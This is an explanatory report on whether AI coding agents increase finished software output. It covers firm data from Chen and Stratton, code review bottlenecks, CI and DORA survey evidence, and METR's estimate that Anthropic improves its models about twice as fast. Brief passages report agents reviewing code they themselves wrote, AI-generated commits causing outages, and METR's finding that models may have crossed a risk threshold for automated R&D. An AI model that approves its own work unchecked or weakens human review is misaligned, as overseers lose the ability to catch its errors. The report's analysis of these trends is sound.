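The new apps can also cause other people problems that none of the usage figures would reflect. A former head of the App Store has warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and help people distribute malware, according to TechSpot (2026).

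### What would loosen the limit

In the weak-link model, a tool increases releases more when it helps at a stage closer to the release. With the fitted values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling the number of pull requests raises them by about 25%, because the gain passes through two further stages instead of five. The model therefore implies that tools that test a change or prepare a release should increase releases more than tools that only write more code.

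Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if future tools write code that needs less checking or take over more of the later stages. Agents have been moving in this direction, and asynchronous ones already open pull requests themselves. The study's main estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025, so some of the narrowing may already have happened.

Organizations can also reassign people. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller, so they spend less time coordinating, and putting more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also suggests using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. These are reasonable conclusions from the model, but the study didn't test them. Reassigning people is probably the most promising, because the model's low ceiling depends on keeping human effort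 at the later stages fixed. One place companies may need more people is code review, where delays can hold up finished changes.

Demand for software is harder to expand than supply. If a company doubles the number of apps it releases, its customers don't have twice as much time to use them. Faster releases are most useful when people are already waiting for something, such as a fix for a bug that causes errors in their spreadsheets every month.

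### What these counts leave out

Demirer and colleagues say the most notable gap in their data is enterprise and internal software. A company that builds a tool for its own warehouse has no reason to put it in an app store and may never publish a formal release. If the tool saves twenty people an hour a day, it could be worth far more than most new apps, but it would not appear in the study's figures.

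Internal software also avoids the problem of users not finding it, because the people who need it often ask for it and know when it arrives. A larger share of the extra code might therefore be used. But companies may require more checks and approvals before a change goes live, so less of it might be released.

The app-store figures also cover only new apps, but many professional developers spend their time improving existing software. If an agent helps the budgeting app's team fix the time zone bug and add the download button, users get a better app, but the number of new apps stays the same. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and three months of ratings for new apps can't show whether older apps improved.

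Some people also write software only for themselves, such as a script that renames their photos, and never release it. This kind of working software may have grown the most, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of it there is.

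## Whether firms finish more work, and the role of code review

App-store figures miss most of the software that companies build and maintain. But companies usually keep a list of the work they want done, so researchers can check whether the companies get through it faster once they have coding agents. Chen and Stratton did this for 718 firms. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they found that the firms produced much more code, but they found no clear rise in finished work.

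### What the 718 firms produced

The records came from Jellyfish, which connects to its customers' systems to track the work of their engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, updates to issues and calendar meetings. They also show each firm's use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

The study's staggered difference-in-differences design gives a fair comparison only if a firm's adoption date is largely unrelated to how the firm would have developed without the tool. Chen and Stratton argue that the date depends heavily on procurement, because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. Their argument is plausible, but managers who push a new tool through quickly may be changing other things at the same time.

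After firms adopted AI assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant. These figures are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never used an agent. If 60% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each produces 40% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 24%.

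The researchers measured finished work using Jira, a program for tracking issues. They counted an issue as resolved once its code was running in the live product, which is closer to the user than a merge. They also counted completed epics, which are groups of issues that make up a whole project or feature. For the budgeting app, spreadsheet exports might be an epic, and the download button one of its issues.

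Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was distinguishable from zero. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Agents would therefore have raised the number of issues a firm resolved from 100 a month to at most about 112, while its developers opened 23% more pull requests.

One possible explanation is that the issues had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted length didn't change after adoption. Some finished work may still have escaped the count:

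- A developer with an agent might fix a small fault on the spot, without anyone filing an issue for it.
- Two issues can have the same predicted length even if one gets better tests or cleaner code.
- Epics can take many months, and agents only began to spread in early 2025, so the data may end too soon to show a gain in whole projects.

The study also found no detectable change in employment. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, as listed on LinkedIn. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. On the best estimates, though, the average adopter finished slightly more work with the same number of staff, while also paying for agents.

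### Newer data show more finished work

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026. Woodruff, who writes about software development, reports the new figures:

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, at most 12% | 13.7% more, borderline significant |
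| Review time | 49% longer | 56.1% longer |
| Comments per pull request | 35% more | 38.6% more |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper limit in the August version, but the two results don't really conflict. If "borderline" refers to the usual 5% threshold, the new confidence interval runs from about zero to 27%, which overlaps with the old range. During the five extra months, newer agents also came out and firms had more time to get used to them. The set of firms changed as well, so the whole difference can't be attributed to better tools.

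Taken at face value, the November figures put the gain in resolved issues at about 38% of the gain in pull requests (13.7/35.7). Most of the gain in pull requests still didn't carry through to resolved issues, but the August result no longer supports the claim that agents don't help firms finish more work.

### Finished code waits for a reviewer

Chen and Stratton attribute the lost gain to a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more requests for changes. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI. The average pull request size didn't change significantly.

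The researchers interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. The senior engineer reviewed the junior's work about once a week. An agent that finishes a change on Monday instead of Tuesday doesn't get it to users any sooner if nobody reviews it until Friday.

Even where reviewers are less scarce, a modest increase in pull requests can lengthen the wait a great deal. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between submission and the end of a review as

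W = 1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of reviews a team can do per day and a is the number of pull requests that arrive per day. (It assumes that pull requests arrive at random and that the time each review takes also varies at random.) Suppose a team can do 10 reviews a day and gets 6 pull requests. The average time is 1/4 of a working day, or 2 hours. If the number of pull requests rises by 23%, to 7.38 a day, the average time rises to about 3 hours. But a team that already had 8 a day would now have 9.84, and its average time would go from half a day to more than six days.

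This is also why a firm-wide average can hide large differences between teams. Teams with time to spare would barely notice the extra pull requests, while a team that depends on one busy expert could nearly stop.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI's changes as thoroughly as those written by people. The survey is weaker evidence than the company records because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

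### Too much code, weaker drafts or stricter rules

Reviews could have slowed down for at least three reasons, each of which would need a different remedy. Agents may produce more code than reviewers have time to check, the code may need more correction, or firms may have tightened their approval rules.

#### Too much code

Volume must be part of the explanation, because developers opened 23% more pull requests. The November figures also fit this, with pull requests waiting 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, according to Woodruff.

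But volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers asked for changes on nearly twice as large a share of pull requests, since an overloaded reviewer would more likely let small problems go. It also doesn't explain why the part of the review after a reviewer had started took 58.5% longer in the November version.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of pull requests and the rate of change requests each add to review work. Suppose a reviewer looks at every pull request once, and once more if she asked for changes. Before agents, 100 pull requests would need 113 looks. After agents, there are 123 pull requests and 25% go back for changes, so they need about 154 looks. At the old rate of change requests, they would need 139. Volume therefore accounts for about 26 of the 41 extra looks, and the higher rate of change requests for the other 15. The calculation leaves out how long each look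 takes, so it probably understates the effect of weaker drafts.

#### Weaker drafts

The study found more change requests on pull requests of the same size, as we would expect if agents' code needs more correction. Similarly, on Microsoft's .NET team, people had to add commits to about half of the agent's merged pull requests but only a tenth of those that people had started.

The rise in change requests, from 13% to 25% of pull requests, is large enough that either agents wrote a considerable share of the code in these firms or reviewers became stricter with everyone. Suppose reviewers still asked for changes on 13% of the pull requests written by people. If agents wrote half of all pull requests, reviewers must have asked for changes on 37% of the agents' work to bring the average to 25%, which seems realistic. If agents wrote only an eighth, that rate would have to be above 100%, which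 is impossible.

The rise in comments is less convincing evidence of weak drafts. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and that the tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes comments by AI, and there were almost none before, the number of comments by people rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). The two figures may not cover exactly the same period, so this estimate is only a reason for caution. AI reviewers appeared on just 10.8% of pull requests, and on those they wrote about twice as many comments as an average pull request received in total.

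Reviewers can catch the problems in weak drafts, so the finished software isn't necessarily worse. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, and Jellyfish found no sign of worse code quality in a preliminary version of the study covering 500 companies. Since developers were writing more code, a steady number of bug reports is a fairly good result. But the study has no data on outages, and one serious outage can do more harm than dozens of minor bugs.

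#### Stricter approval rules

The same junior engineer told the researchers that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. This rule would lengthen the wait for approval even if all the code were excellent. Senior engineers may also ask for more changes than other reviewers.

This was one anecdote from 21 interviews, so it's unclear how many firms have such rules. The company introduced the rule because of bad code, so the rule partly reflects the quality of the drafts. But it could remain after agents improve, and the firm would then keep spending time on checks that no longer catch much.

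A researcher could separate the two causes by giving reviewers a mix of code by people and by agents without saying which is which. If reviewers asked for changes equally often on both, the agents' drafts would be fine, and the rules or the reviewers' suspicions would explain the rise in change requests. Comparing firms that changed their approval rules with firms that didn't would also help. Until someone does such a study, the most reasonable view is that volume accounts for much of the waiting and weaker drafts for much of the rise in change requests, with approval rules adding to both at some firms.

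### What firms did about it

More reviewers would help with a higher volume of drafts, whatever their quality, and volume caused most of the extra work even in the calculation above. *Pipeline Mag* therefore goes too far when it argues that adding reviewers may be the wrong remedy if the drafts are weak.

In line with the weak-link model, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that faster coding can't raise output while review stays the same, and may just lengthen the review queue.

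But developers often both write and review code. If an agent saves a developer two hours of coding, she can spend them reading her colleagues' pull requests. Firms seem to have made this switch on a large scale. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. Since the number of lines rose by 44%, each hour of coding produced about 1.86 times as many lines as before. So faster coding can relieve a bottleneck in review, as long as firms let developers spend the saved time on review.

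How far they can move depends on who understands the code. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new hire can't take over reviewing a payment system in the first week. A developer who let an agent write most of a component may also know it less well than if she had written it herself.

Firms could also use AI for more of their code review. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written. This saves time, but an agent that misinterpreted the request when writing the code may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI's code.

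Chen and Stratton simulated how the speed of code review affects software output. If review continues at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4% over the same period, or about 35% a year. A five-year projection from a model fitted to such recent data shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but the gap shows why firms will be tempted to cut back on review. Woodruff worries that they'll do it by letting more changes through unread, which would shorten measured review times just as much as a real improvement would.

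### Reviews also changed where there were no agents

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. In the repositories with agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is the opposite of what happened in the firms.

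Reviews changed in the same way in the repositories with and without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the agents seem responsible for careless reviewing. The only large effect associated with agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing improved a little, and coding effort stayed about the same.

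This doesn't overturn the findings from the firms, since Chen and Stratton also had a comparison group. But it is a good reason to distrust any manager who says reviews got slower after the firm bought agents and has no comparison group.

The open-source comparison also has a weakness, because hidden AI use in the other repositories could explain part of the "wider trends".

The results probably point in opposite directions because the two settings differ. A company that sells software to a bank is accountable for mistakes and can have its senior engineers spend more time reviewing. A volunteer maintainer who receives twice as many pull requests can only read each one less carefully or leave it unread. The extra code may therefore cause delays in companies and less careful review in open source.

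### Between the merge and the user

Changes can also get stuck after review. Many teams use a service that automatically builds and tests their software, first on a developer's own branch and then on the main branch. CircleCI, which sells such a service, reports in its *2026 State of Software Delivery* that for the median team on its platform, activity on developers' branches rose by about 15% over a year, while activity on the main branch fell by about 7%. Only about 71% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years.

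This looks much like the pattern in the Jellyfish firms, with more code written and less of it reaching the end of the development process. But CircleCI profits when companies conclude that they need better testing, so it has an interest in presenting the problem this way. Its data also don't compare teams with and without agents, so other changes could explain part of the decline. A team that combines several changes into one merge will also have less activity on its main branch without delivering less.

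The gains on CircleCI's platform were also uneven. Total activity nearly doubled for the top 5% of teams but rose by only about 4% for the median team, so an average over all teams would describe neither well.

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys people who work in software about how their teams deliver it. It distinguishes throughput from stability, meaning how rarely released changes fail or need urgent repair. In its 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly lower throughput and lower stability. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

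These correlations between survey answers can't show that AI caused either change, and Google also sells AI coding tools. But the combination makes sense, because a team that releases twice as many changes and tests each half as well will deliver more and break more. The budgeting app's users may not be better off if they get the download button a week early but the app crashes whenever they export a year of purchases.

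DORA also describes an early dip, in which teams get less done because they're learning the tools, checking their output and adapting tests and approvals to handle more changes. If that's right, a study that follows firms for only a few months after adoption will understate the eventual gain. The rise in resolved issues between the August and November versions of Chen and Stratton's paper fits this account, but better tools would explain it equally well. Managers can also use the dip as an excuse by always saying that the gains are about to arrive. The account would be more convincing if DORA said in advance how long the dip should last.

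### The contrary case of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that agents can speed up an entire organization's final output. METR found that Anthropic, which uses its own models heavily, was improving them at about twice its earlier pace. Better models are the company's most important output, and writing software is only part of producing them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured the pace of improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared its growth since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025.

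The index had grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference between the two estimates could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

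#### How much of it is due to AI

METR's tentative figure of 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the work. If Anthropic's pace of model improvement doubled, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without AI the pace would still be 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore make improvement 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace actually rose to only 1.4 times the old one, AI would make improvement about 1.3 times as fast.

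Anthropic cannot be compared with a version of itself without AI, so attributing the acceleration to AI depends mostly on ruling out other causes. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought other factors unrelated to AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

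Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this figure into several economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful given how wordy AI's code can be. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

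#### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

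Anthropic has a commercial reason to look fast, since it sells these tools and was preparing to list its shares. But METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. If Anthropic had wanted to exaggerate its speed, it would hardly have understated it in the August report.

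The larger problem is that the index mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress may have been slower on the messier work that takes up much of a developer's week. The index also doesn't measure how many people or how much money the faster growth required, so a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores doesn't mean that finished work per employee doubled.

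### Why a firm built around agents might differ

A 1.7-fold gain at Anthropic and a 14% gain at the average Jellyfish firm can both be roughly right, because the two figures measure different kinds of output and the firms differ in ways that should affect the size of the gain.

Merged code at Anthropic grew eightfold, while lines of code at the Jellyfish firms rose 30% to 44%. The most obvious difference is how much engineers use agents. The Jellyfish figures cover firms that have adopted agents, whether most of their engineers use them all day or a few try them once a week. The eightfold figure compares two periods and includes the effects of every other change at the company, so it isn't directly comparable with the Jellyfish figures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

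Anthropic's staff also have early access to new models and know their weaknesses well. The data Chen and Stratton published in August end in March 2026, while METR's assessment runs to late October. Agents are improving so fast that those seven months could matter as much as any difference between the companies.

The kind of work probably matters most. A researcher testing a new training method can have an agent write the experiment, run it and look at the score. The code may be ugly, but nobody has to maintain it, and the score partly replaces a reviewer's check. At the company behind the budgeting app, the download button has to work for every user, fit with the monthly email and stay reliable for years. No single score can confirm all that, so somebody who knows the app has to read the code.

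That difference could explain why Chen and Stratton found a bottleneck in ordinary firms while METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious one that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. People still do much of the hardest work even at Anthropic, where METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

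Firms can copy some of this. They can write better automated tests, so that reviewers have less to check by hand, and give the people who know the code best more time to review it. They can also keep experiments and internal tools separate from code that customers depend on, and review the experiments and tools more lightly. But a hospital or a bank can't turn most of its software into experiments, so its gain from agents will depend more on how quickly someone can confirm that a change is safe. Activity among the top teams on CircleCI's testing platform suggests that some ordinary companies get far more from these tools than the median company, but it doesn't show whether their customers noticed a difference.
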